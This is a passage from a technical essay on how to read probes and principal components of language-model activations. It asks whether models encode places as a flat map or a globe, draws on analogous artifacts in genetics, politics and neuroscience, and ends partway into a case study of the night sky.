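That comparison is unreliable because landmarks cluster on land, with few in the Pacific, where the two layouts differ most. For example, a pure globe code predicts longitude with an R² of 6/π², or 0.61, for places spread evenly around a single parallel. Leaving out places within 60° of the 180° line raises the R² to 0.95. So the 0.88 that Barenholtz measured for longitude in Llama-2-7B does not rule out a globe, even though it is well above 9/16.

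The zero in the table also depends on which places are sampled. For places spread evenly along the 45th parallel from Oregon to the Danube delta, a pure flat code predicts the x axis with an R² of 0.88, because x increases with longitude over most of that range.

For real landmarks, the expected values have to come from a simulation on the actual list. A researcher can build artificial activations from the true coordinates of the same places, once as a globe code and once as a flat code, and run the same probe on them with the same split and penalty. Real activations are noisy, so the researcher should add enough noise to each artificial code to lower the fit to its own coordinates to the fit observed in the model. Each code's score on the other target is then the score to expect from a model that uses that code. The simulation takes little compute because it doesn't require running a language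 model.

### Why both probes can fit the same model

Activations have thousands of entries and can hold many functions of position at once, so neither pure code describes them realistically. A few extra functions are enough to make the wrong target fit. Adding the square of longitude to the flat code raises its R² for the x axis on evenly spread places from 0 to 0.85. Conversely, if the activations contain waves of longitude (sin λ, sin 2λ, sin 3λ and so on), the first wave alone predicts longitude with an R² of 0.61, the first three with 0.83 and the first five with 0.89. The remaining error is concentrated near the 180° line, where longitude jumps but the waves are continuous.

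In an extreme case, the activations contain no layout and record only which of 24 equal bands of longitude a place is in, with a separate entry for each band. A probe can assign each band its middle longitude and reach an R² of 0.998. It can just as easily assign each band the cosine and sine of that longitude, reaching 0.994 on both along the equator. It would do equally well if the researcher first shuffled the 24 bands into a random order. As with the country code in the earlier sections, the researcher's target determines whether the probe produces a flat map, a globe or a meaningless arrangement.

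Modell's search through smooth functions of position suggests that Llama-2-7B is rich in this way. At every layer, three of the functions were considerably easier to read than the rest. That number is only weak evidence for the globe's x, y and z, because all the places were in the mainland United States, and a piece of the globe that size is nearly flat. There are also theoretical reasons to expect a mixture. Karkada and colleagues derived wave-like components from word statistics, and Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. On a sphere, the globe's x, y and z are the simplest waves in such a series.

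The general form of the argument comes from Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt's *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026). They start from the known result that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input (random features) can closely approximate almost any smooth function of that input. In a simulation, they drew pairs of numbers from a square, passed them through 256 fixed random waves, and fed the result to a small untrained network. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the original pair almost perfectly, but a plot of the activations showed that the network had bent the square into a saddle.

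Probes do not succeed on every network. Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3, an image model, on drawn scenes with people and animals in known positions. Their probe reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on an untrained copy (0.66 with a better-tuned penalty). The argument also assumes that the input determines the position. A picture of a fish shows where the fish is, but a language model must first learn where Oslo is. Once its activations determine a place's location in some form, further nonlinear processing tends to make both flat and globe coordinates readable. A good fit to either is therefore evidence that the model has learned roughly where places are, but not evidence for one projection over the other.

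### Direct comparisons on cities

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared the layouts directly in three models with two to three billion parameters each. Their prompts stated which city each of three people lived in and then asked who lived closest to one of them. They chose well-known cities and sampled them evenly by location, which helps because the layouts differ when the cities are evenly spread.

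Their method turns each candidate shape into a rule for the distance between two cities. For the flat map it is the distance on a latitude–longitude grid, and for the sphere the straight line through the Earth. They also tried the distance along the Earth's surface, and a cylinder, on which longitude runs round in a circle and latitude is height. The method lays out points in three dimensions so that their distances match the rule, and fits a linear map from the activations to that layout. For the flat map and the sphere, the layouts are just the familiar coordinates, so the fitted maps are close relatives of Gurnee and Tegmark's probe and jacob_drori's. The score, called stress, is

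S = Σ(distance found − distance intended)² / Σ(distance intended)²,

summed over pairs of held-out cities. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, for which higher is better.

The sphere scored highest in all three models, at 2.14 to 2.29. Surface distance came next at 1.98 to 2.12, and the flat map and the cylinder scored between 1.77 and 2.07. If the logarithm is natural, the errors are 10 to 12% of the squared distances for the sphere and 13 to 15% for the better of the flat map and the cylinder.

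This is the best published evidence that language models arrange cities on something rounder than a flat map, but the margin is small and the comparison may be unfair. The flat target jumps at 180° longitude, which makes it harder to fit from almost any rich representation, including one with no particular shape. Shapes can also differ in the score they get when the labels carry no information. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels in their experiments on dates and times, circles scored about 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and logarithmically spaced lines about 0.5. Those were different tasks, but the gap is larger than the 0.18 to 0.23 that separates the sphere from the flat and cylindrical shapes on cities. A shuffled-label score for each of the four shapes would show how much of the sphere's lead to discount.

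Tiblias and colleagues note that scores for different shapes are often close together, and they suggest that a model may hold several valid layouts at once and select among them by context. The models answered the question about the nearest person correctly only 49 to 55% of the time, when guessing between the two other people would be right 50% of the time. So if these models do have a globe, it helped them little on this task.

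### Across the 180° line

A flat map and a globe differ most at the jump in longitude at the 180° meridian, so it makes sense to test there. Anadyr and Nome are 17° of longitude apart on a globe but 343° apart on a flat map. If the model's layout is flat, their activations should differ about as much as those of any two places at opposite ends of the map. If it is a globe, their activations should differ no more than those of other pairs 800 kilometres apart.

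*Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (2026) applies this test to location encoders, networks that take a pair of coordinates and return a list of numbers describing the place. It compares points a millionth of a degree on either side of the line. The encoders SINR and SatCLIP gave practically identical outputs for both points. GeoCLIP's outputs differed by 1.04 to 1.30 and Climplicit's by 0.79 to 1.22, so these two networks have a cut in their map.

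The test is harder with a language model because places must be given by name, and few well-known places lie near the 180° meridian. Models also tend to know these places badly. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) found that location probes perform poorly in Oceania. Large errors around Fiji could therefore come from a cut in the map or from the model's ignorance of the area. To tell these apart, a researcher would compare pairs of places across the meridian with pairs elsewhere that are equally far apart and equally obscure. The two places in each pair should also be in different countries, because a representation that recorded only the country would still put Fiji's islands on either side of the meridian together.

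In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) came close to this test. They gave names such as "Manhattan, United States" to a Google embedding model, which returns a single vector for a whole text. They then drew an axis between a few seed cities, rather than fitting a probe, and ranked the other cities by their position along it. They split the world into three stretches. On the stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan, which crosses the 180° line, the recovered order correlated with the true order at r = 0.931, compared with 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest and 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo.

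The correlation alone is weak evidence, because an axis that only separated Asia and Oceania from the Americas could also produce a fairly high r. The other statistic, Kendall's τ, is more informative. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Suppose that the seeds came from the two ends of the stretch, as they normally do in this method, and that the embedding held only a flat longitude. Auckland would then fall beyond Tokyo, and Honolulu beyond Manhattan. The axis would order every pair on opposite sides of the ocean correctly and every pair on the same side backwards. Pairs on opposite sides make up at most about half of all pairs, so τ could not rise much above 0, but the measured value was 0.848.

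That counts against a purely flat longitude in this model. It doesn't establish that longitude is circular, because any representation in which nearby cities are similar would pass, and the country names in the text make passing easier. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude, and they are still working on a circular projection to check.

Even a clean result at the 180° line would not rule out a cylinder, because a cylinder has no cut there either. Places in the Arctic can distinguish a cylinder from a globe. Tromsø in Norway and Utqiagvik in Alaska are 176° of longitude apart, so a cylinder puts them on opposite sides, almost two radii from each other. On a globe, the straight line between them is 0.67 radii, because the short way runs over the pole. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on a language model, and it has the same problem with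 obscure names.

### Fewer dimensions, and the fit in reverse

The table's values for each axis give another test, and the x axis is the informative one. The test has little power when applied to all the activations, because a few extra functions of position are enough to recover x. Restricting the probe to the largest few principal components makes the test much more powerful, since a space of three or four dimensions cannot hold both a flat map and a globe unless most of their axes coincide. Gurnee and Tegmark restricted their probe in this way, but only with latitude and longitude as the target. Running both targets at each number of components, and reporting every axis separately, would show which layout appears first. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) reports such a comparison for the night sky, within the top eight components. For the Earth,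 the comparison is still a proposal based on the calculation.

Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the regression, predicting the activations from the coordinates. In their simulation, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's activations and 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, even though an ordinary probe did almost perfectly on both. Applied to geography, the reverse fit measures how much of the variance in place names' activations a given map explains. If the activations were a pure globe code, the globe's coordinates would explain all of the variance, and latitude and longitude would explain only 52%.

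A globe has three coordinates and a flat map two, which gives the globe an advantage. Kutluozen and colleagues offer a correction that divides the reverse R² by the share of variance the three largest principal components explain, since no set of three coordinates can explain more. In one set of drawn scenes, the positions explained 21% of the variance in DINOv3's activations out of a possible 61%, or about a third. The corrected figure for the untrained copy was a twentieth.

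They propose using these measures on published probes for space and time, but have not done so. In their own tests on standard image benchmarks, they wrote the same factors in three ways, and in two out of six cases the choice changed whether the trained or the untrained network scored better. The analyst therefore still has to choose coordinates when using the reverse fit, which also misses a map that occupies directions of small variance.

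Predicting activations from location cannot replace the forward fit, which predicts location from activations. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed networks' internal representations towards a chosen shape during training. When the world was a torus (the surface of a ring) and the imposed shape was a Gaussian cloud, the state of the world predicted the representation with an R² of 0.986, but the representation recovered the state of the world with an R² of only 0.493. A map could likewise explain nearly all the variation in a model's activations even if those activations recovered only about half the variation in location.

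### Warped maps as rival targets

If rich activations can fit many targets, we need to know how much better they fit the true map than a false one of similar difficulty. Shuffled coordinates are too easy to beat because they destroy every relation between neighbours. A deliberately warped map is a better control because it keeps neighbours together but gets the larger layout wrong. The tests below follow from this argument, but none of the studies discussed here has run them.

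One such target is a flat map with the cut in a different place. For example, longitude can be measured eastward from a cut at 30° west, through the Atlantic. All meridians are equivalent in a pure globe code, so for evenly spread places it predicts the new longitude as well as the old one, with an R² of 9/16. A flat code with its own cut at 180° predicts the new longitude far worse. If a share p of places moves from one end of the map to the other, the correlation between old and new longitude is 1 − 6p(1 − p). Here p is 150/360, which gives an R² of 0.21. A researcher could try a cut at every meridian and plot the score. A peak at 180°, well above the simulated globe code's score on the same list of places, would be good evidence that the model stores a flat map with the usual edges. The simulation is needed here too, because a cut through the empty Pacific separates fewer neighbours than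 a cut through Europe, whatever the model contains.

A twisted globe is a good target to compare with the ordinary globe. The twist moves each place east by twice its latitude, so Cairo, at 30° north, shifts by 60° to the longitude of Dhaka, while places on the equator stay where they are and places south of it move west. The result is still a sphere with no cut, and places close together stay fairly close. A pure globe code predicts the twisted globe's polar axis perfectly, but the other two axes with an R² of only 0.36. The code of 24 bands, refined with bands of latitude, would fit the twisted globe nearly as well as the real one. So if a probe on Llama-3 did almost equally well on both, jacob_drori's globe would show that the activations contain a lot of information about location, but it would show little about how they arrange that information.

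Modell's method searches for the functions of position that the activations predict best, but the analyst still has to choose what kind of surface those functions are defined on. Modell used a rectangular grid for the United States. For the whole Earth, a rectangular grid would bring back the cut at 180° longitude.

All of these tests would be easier to trust after a trial on a model whose layout the experimenter controls. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) nearly provides one. Its networks learn geometric tasks about cities at real coordinates in a deliberately flat world, with x and y set to ten times longitude and latitude. The researchers began with a sphere and switched to a plane partly because it makes linear probing cleaner. In that world Anadyr and Nome are 343° apart, and a flat map is the correct answer. Training the same network once on flat distances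 and once on distances over a globe would show whether the 180° test, the restricted probes and the warped targets can distinguish the two.

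## Reading principal components: shapes that appear without labels

Principal component analysis has no target coordinates, so the analyst can't decide beforehand whether its map will be flat or round. A plot of the top two or three components shows the directions in which the items vary most. A map in such a plot supports the distance claim in a way that a probe's map can't. For example, the country code's equally spaced points vary equally in every direction, so the components would put Norway north of Egypt only by chance.

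The analyst still makes choices, and Karkada and colleagues record theirs in unusual detail. One choice is which items to include. Twelve month names differ mainly in time of year, so time of year is likely to dominate their components. If the list also contained rivers and footballers, the months would probably form one small clump. When they computed the components of static embeddings, they left out "May" because the word also expresses permission. For the US states, they skipped the first component of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest. They also gave Gemma each state in the sentence "The location of the US state x", which steers the model toward geography. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the finished plot would not know that it omits a larger, non-geographic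 component.

The balance of places in the list also affects the components. The top components capture the most variance, and a region that supplies most of the places accounts for most of it. If nine tenths of the places were British railway stations, the top components would mostly show the layout of Britain.

### A ring of four places

The shapes have a simple origin. Suppose four places, A, B, C and D, are evenly spaced around a ring, and the similarity of two places (the dot product of their vectors) depends only on how far apart they are. The similarity is 1 for a place with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposites.

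| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The principal components come from the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of values, one per place, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. The number that scales it is its eigenvalue. One example is the list (1, 0, −1, 0). Multiplying it by row A gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, by row B 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, by row C −0.8 and by row D 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also has an eigenvalue of 0.8, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has 2.2 and (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.2.

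Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the average vector, which removes the constant list and its eigenvalue of 2.2. The remaining eigenvalues are proportional to the variance of each component, so the two components with eigenvalue 0.8 together account for 1.6/1.8, or 89%, of the variance. Their lists are the cosine and sine of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, so plotting one against the other puts A at the right, B at the top, C at the left and D at the bottom of a circle. The last component alternates between positive and negative, so adding it as a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle. Three-dimensional plots of the twelve months have the same shape, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp.

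Wave-shaped components appear on any evenly spaced ring where similarity depends only on distance. Turning the ring by one place leaves the table of similarities unchanged, so a component turned by one place must still be a component with the same eigenvalue. Sine and cosine waves meet this condition because a shifted sine is a mixture of a sine and a cosine. Physicists know the result from crystals and magnets. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives wave-like components for any system on a regular grid whose statistics are the same everywhere.

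Four places are too few for a circle to mean much. If every pair had a similarity of 0.4, the three remaining eigenvalues would all be 0.6. Any two components would then hold 67% of the variance, and the analyst could rotate them to draw the same circle with the places in any order. The data account only for the rise from 67% to 89% and for A having the same neighbours on the circle as on the ring.

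### From word counts to waves

Karkada and colleagues apply this reasoning to text. If words i and j make up shares P_i and P_j of a text and occur near each other at a rate P_ij, their normalised co-occurrence is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

A pair that occurs at four times the chance rate scores 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, close to its pointwise mutual information of log 4 = 1.39. An unrelated pair scores 0, and no pair can score above 2 or below −2. Methods like word2vec roughly store the strongest eigenvectors of this table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. If the table has translation symmetry, the embeddings must therefore consist of waves.

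In English Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months does depend mainly on the interval between them, and it fades roughly exponentially. Let x run from −1 to 1 over the year, and let σ set how slowly the co-occurrence fades. The theory then gives each month the coordinates

a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …

up to a common factor, with aₙ² = 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²) when the points are dense. The slowest waves are the largest, so the top two components draw a circle.

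Historical years don't wrap round, so the waves no longer come in equal pairs, and their frequencies have to fit the two ends of the range. If σ is half the length of the range, the first three components are waves with frequencies of 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91 (in the same units, the ring's are 3.14, 3.14 and 6.28), and they hold 45%, 20% and 9% of the variance. The first rises from one end to the other, apart from a slight turn near the ends, and the second rises and comes back down, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. Any other pair gives a more tangled loop, called a Lissajous curve. A one-dimensional quantity therefore spreads over many components, and you can't find its number of dimensions by counting the large ones.

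Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the word counts instead of fitting it to the embeddings, which makes the comparison a real test. The predicted shapes for the calendar months and for the years 1700 to 2020 agreed well with static embeddings of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma. In the word embeddings, the theory predicted the frequencies of the waves and their relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes. Storan and colleagues repeated the test for months on a much smaller text of 17 million words. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual positions was 0.96 over the first four components, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the month names gave 0.35, which is well above zero because they let the predicted circles rotate to fit best.

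The evidence for geography is weaker. States don't form a regular grid, so Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table for the 48 contiguous states, in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between their centres, and computed its principal components numerically. They chose the table's two parameters by visual inspection, though they say the shapes barely depend on these values. The top components varied slowly across the country and looked similar to those of static embeddings, Gemma and a related text-embedding model. Karkada and colleagues made this comparison only by eye and gave no score for how well the components matched. Their plots of the similarities between states also show influences other than distance.

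A circle can appear in the components without a circle in the physical world. Storan and colleagues computed the same kind of table for the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales and recovered the circle of fifths, which musicians use to arrange related keys. Chords have no location, so the circle can only reflect how Bach used them. The month circle in Wikipedia likewise reflects how people write about months, though they write that way largely because of the seasons.

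### How many components a map needs

The wave theory also explains why Gurnee and Tegmark needed many components for an accurate map but only a few to get places into the right order. A coordinate such as longitude increases in a straight line, and a probe has to approximate that line by adding waves together. The slowest waves give the overall trend, and each faster one brings the approximation closer. Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best probe falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) for large r, where r is the number of components kept and D is the number of dimensions. The proof assumes evenly spaced items on a range that wraps around.

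On a map, D is 2 because waves can run in every direction, so the number of waves up to a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency. Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many components on a ring and four times as many on a map. The typical error in kilometres is the square root of the squared error, so halving it on a map takes 16 times as many components. The table follows from that argument, applied to a ring and to a square map that wraps round in both directions.

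| Fastest wave kept (cycles across the range) | Components on a ring | Components on a map | R² of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 28 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 12 | 112 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 24 | 440 | 0.95 |

A map built from 28 components can be blurrier than one built from 440, even when both come from the same model. Comparing two models' maps is therefore fair only if the analyst keeps the same number of components for both or reports results across the full range of component counts.

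The slow improvement comes largely from the jump where the range wraps round, as with longitude at the 180° line. An open range has no such jump. Under the theory's formula for open ranges, with σ at half the length, the first component alone would predict position with an R² of 0.95. So if similarity in a model merely fades with distance across the United States, a probe for latitude and longitude should do well there with very few components. But when Karkada and colleagues tested real embeddings on the years 1900 to 2020, an open range, the error fell at the slower rate, possibly because word vectors also encode things other than date.

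Keeping more components helps only up to a point. In the same test, a probe fitted to 60 years without a ridge penalty reached zero training error once it had about 60 components, and its error on the other 60 years rose sharply. A well-chosen penalty removed this spike in error.

SOCR, a teaching resource at the University of Michigan, lists several rules for deciding how many components to keep. One is parallel analysis, which keeps the components with more variance than random data of the same size would produce. This can guard against noise, but it won't remove the waves, because smooth data put more variance into those components than independent random numbers would.

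### Deleting the links between months

The months form a circle even without data on how often they appear together. Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence entries for all pairs of months with zero, the value for unrelated words, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000. The circle remained, with the months in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrence values.

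The information came from other words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" the other way round, so December and January resemble each other through the company they keep. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, each seasonal word i has a preferred time of year tᵢ, and the probability of using it at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is highest at zero and falls away on both sides. Averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their preferred times. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of such words, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 entries. With enough seasonal words, it hardly matters.

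The circle survives the deletions only because the embedding is compressed. An embedding with as many numbers per word as there are words could store each deleted entry as a zero, and the circle would disappear. An embedding with 1,000 numbers per word has to keep the patterns that many words share, such as the season.

In a smaller experiment, ten hand-picked seasonal words were enough to put the months in order without any month-to-month counts. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not produce the correct order. With words drawn from the hundred most seasonal, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words used.

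Even static embeddings can thus recover relations that no text states, so this ability alone does not distinguish a transformer from word statistics. The commenter whestler had expected a model of geography to recover such relations. Karkada and colleagues expect static embeddings to do so for geography too, where thousands of words are associated with particular regions, but they ran the deletion only on months.

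### Arches in votes and waves in genes

Researchers in other fields saw these shapes decades earlier and repeatedly over-interpreted them. Psychologists call the arch the Guttman effect and ecologists call it a horseshoe. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) explains where it comes from. Multidimensional scaling takes a table of dissimilarities and places points so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. If the dissimilarities are straight-line distances, the method gives the same picture as principal component analysis.

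"Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods" (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) applies multidimensional scaling to 401 members of the US House of Representatives, using 669 votes from 2005. The distance d between two members is the share of votes on which they disagreed. The dissimilarity is 1 − exp(−d), which compresses large distances because small ones are more trustworthy. The plot shows two horseshoes, one for each party. The first component separates the parties, and the next two each bend one party into a curve.

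Diaconis and colleagues explained the bend by imagining politicians evenly spaced along a line from left to right. With exact distances, scaling would return a straight line. Once large distances are compressed, each extreme is hardly further from the other than from politicians just past the middle. A straight line would put the extremes too far apart, so it has to bend. The solution for evenly spaced politicians consists of waves with frequencies of 3.67 and 6.39 on a line of length 1. Karkada and colleagues' formula gives the same frequencies for historical years when σ equals the length of the range. The same equation describes the arch of politicians and the arch of years in a language model, so the bend cannot be something the language model learned about history.

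The order along the curve largely agreed with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives members based on 20 votes. Where the two disagreed, the order reflected differences that the ratings missed. The Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht both had a rating of 15% because each had taken the liberal side three times, but never on the same vote. Scaling put them 125 places apart. An analyst can check a horseshoe by comparing its order with an outside measure, and its bend with one from evenly spaced points whose similarities fade at the same rate.

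Geneticists had drawn maps in which each region's colour showed its value on one component of genetic variation, and had interpreted the gradients and hills as traces of ancient migrations. In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens simulated a square habitat where organisms migrated equally in every direction at a constant rate, with no special migrations. In all ten runs, the first component was a gradient across the habitat and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was usually a saddle and the fourth a mound or a bowl.

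Four of the ten runs had a gradient from north-west to south-east, which anyone looking for a migration route could have taken for confirmation, but the direction arose by chance in each run. In another simulation, of a habitat along a single line, 12 components passed a standard significance test, although they were successive waves along that one dimension.

The obvious check is to run such a simulation for the actual sampling sites and interpret only what differs from it. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) built this comparison into the analysis in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*. Their model estimates how similarity fades with distance and corrects the components for it. Karkada and colleagues used the artificial table of US states to show that symmetry explains the components. The table could also provide this check for language models,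 since subtracting its predictions from the real similarities would leave whatever distance does not explain.

Novembre and Stephens also analysed greenish warblers, a case in which the shape was informative. These birds live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau. In Siberia, where the two ends of the ring meet, the eastern and western birds overlap but do not interbreed. If genes had flowed all the way round, the components should have formed a closed loop. Instead they formed a horseshoe with the birds in order along it, as they would for a population spread along a line, because genetic similarity breaks where the two ends meet.

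### Waves from random walks and shifted signals

Smoothness alone is enough to produce wave-shaped principal components, even when the data contain no repeating process. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and computed the principal components of the path. Along component k, the position at step t of n followed cos(πkt/n) almost perfectly. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. The variance falls quickly with k, from about 61% of the total for the first component to about 15% for the second.

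A random walk in many dimensions almost never turns back, but it appears to turn back halfway when plotted on its first two principal components. Researchers who plot a network's activations over the course of a text, or its parameters over the course of training, can easily mistake this apparent turn for a real event. To check, they can generate random walks with the same number of steps and similar step sizes, and see whether the real path turns at a different point or bends more sharply.

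Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings over time. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) proved that data without oscillations can have oscillating components if the data are smooth, or if the same signal occurs with small shifts in time or space. Cross-validation does not expose these phantom oscillations, since held-out data are just as smooth. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary by Dyer and Kording (2023), points out that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, which need not match the explanation that looks simplest.

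An example in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how shifts do this. Suppose that every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), scaled by its own factor aᵢ. One component describes the whole population. If neuron i responds slightly early or late, by τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t),

and a second component appears, shaped like the slope of the bell. Larger shifts add a third. An analyst could interpret these as separate signals when there is only one. Aligning the responses before the analysis should make the extra components shrink if they come from the shifts.

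Place names have no time axis, but an analyst can introduce smoothness by accident. Averaging the activations of neighbouring towns, for instance to fill the cells of a grid, makes adjacent cells similar even if the activations are pure noise. The principal components of these averages would then show gradients and saddles across the map. Repeating the averaging with the towns' coordinates shuffled would show how much of the pattern the averaging created.

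### t-SNE and UMAP

A projection onto principal components keeps straight lines straight, and an analyst can calculate how much variance it leaves out. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, have neither property. They find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then move the points on the page until those neighbours are close together. The sizes of the groups, the gaps between them and their relative positions depend heavily on the settings and the starting arrangement.

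Chari and Pachter examined such plots in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023). Each point in their plots is a cell, described by thousands of numbers that record gene activity. They found that the plots extensively distort both local and global distances. To illustrate this, they wrote a program that forces the cells into any outline the user chooses, including an elephant. By several measures, the result preserved the data's structure about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

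Some distortion is unavoidable in two dimensions, where at most three points can all be equally distant from one another. With four points, the largest distance must be at least 1.4 times the smallest. If a model represented 200 countries as equally different from one another, any flat picture would place some pair at least 13 times as far apart as another, and readers would see near and distant countries where the model had no such layout.

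An analyst can check such a plot by correlating the distances between its points with the distances between the original activations, separately for near and far pairs. The analyst can also repeat the projection with other settings and starting points. If a continent moves between runs, its position on the plot isn't meaningful. These methods are better used to suggest groups, which the analyst can then test in the full activation space.

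### Which features of a shape are evidence

The method produces the waves, but the data determine where each item falls on them. If the top two components of a language model's activations put the months in calendar order, or the states roughly where they belong, then similarity in the model follows the calendar or the map. Shuffling the names destroys the order but leaves the shape intact, so a score should measure the order. Storan and colleagues' comparison of 0.96 with 0.35 is the right kind of figure, and the published comparison for US states lacks one.

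Whether a curve is open or closed is also evidence, as the warblers show. On an evenly sampled ring, the top two components have equal variance, while on a line the first has clearly more. The 180° test could therefore be done without a probe, by checking whether the components of cities around one parallel form a ring or an arch. However, the Pacific leaves a gap of more than 90° of longitude at 40° north, which can make a ring look open even if the model's map has no cut. The plot would need to be compared with one simulated for the same cities, with similarities that decrease with distance around the globe.

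Curvature is much weaker evidence. Novembre and Stephens' habitat was flat, but its fourth component was shaped like a mound. Plotting that component with the two gradients turns a flat sheet into a dome, which an analyst hoping to find a globe could mistake for part of one. The choice of components matters more further down the list, since the top 20 alone can be paired in 190 ways. An analyst who finds a map in components 7 and 12 therefore needs to search shuffled or simulated data just as widely for comparison.

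Departures from the predicted waves can be more informative than the waves themselves. In the static embeddings of years, the curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's text about those years is so different. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar representations because each digit is a separate token. Without context, "May" lies off the circle of months in every layer of Gemma. When it follows "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place on the circle over successive layers, which a static embedding can't do because it is the same in every context.

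A map-like arrangement of places could also come from a hierarchy of regional labels, which Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out. Neighbouring places that share labels will have similar representations, so the top components will separate the continents much as a map does. Within a country, regional labels would leave the towns in clumps, while a continuous map would spread them along gradients. An analyst could test this by computing the components for one country's towns at a time.

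## A worked case: the night sky

Astronomers describe positions in the sky by declination, which corresponds to latitude, and right ascension, which corresponds to longitude but runs from 0° to 360°. Both longitude and right ascension jump in value where the circle closes. On Earth the jump falls in the near-empty Pacific, but in the sky it passes through the Great Square of Pegasus, whose corner stars most amateur astronomers know by name. The sky is therefore better than the Earth for comparing round and flat maps.

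In July 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that several language models represent the night sky as a sphere. In October, Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations and concluded that the representation was not a sphere.

### 188 objects and 25 unfinished sentences

Berdnikov and Liokumovich used the names of the 88 official constellations, the 85 brightest stars and 15 other objects, such as the Orion Nebula and the Pleiades. They took the centre of each constellation's area as its position. They put every name into 25 unfinished sentences that ask about the object's surroundings without mentioning coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They ran the resulting 4,700 prompts through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters and recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer.

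They then computed the principal components of each layer, kept the top 4, 8 or 128, and fitted a linear regression from these to x, y and z coordinates on a sphere, the same kind of target that jacob_drori used for the Earth. They predicted each object's position with a regression fitted to all the other objects. In six of the seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85 and the lowest median error between 12° and 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of about 90°.

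A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so these errors are about the size of a constellation. Rigel and Orion also stay in the fit when Betelgeuse is left out. Errors of this size could therefore arise even if the activations recorded only which constellation each object belongs to, but the small number of components counts against this. If the constellations had unrelated labels, like the country code, eight components could capture only about a tenth of the variance in position. Labels for larger regions of the sky would capture more, and testing for them would require leaving out a whole region at a time.

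The sphere's prominence depends on the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also tried generic sentences, such as "the temperature of X is" and "X was named after". With these, the top eight components predicted almost nothing about position, and the top 32 gave a weak signal that faded in later layers. For the main set of prompts, they started with more varied sentences and kept only the kind that scored better, which were about the immediate neighbourhood and specified the night sky. The published scores are therefore close to a best case. But the prompts can't have supplied the map, because nothing in them places Rigel near Betelgeuse.

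Even with the best prompts, the leading component mainly captured something other than the sphere. In Mistral Large 2, one of the clearest cases, it separated stars from constellations, and the sphere appeared mostly in the second to fourth components.

### Sphere, flat chart or true distances

As with maps of the Earth, a good fit to x, y and z does not rule out a flat chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore compared distances. By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances along perpendicular axes add up, so they modelled the squared distance between two objects' activations as

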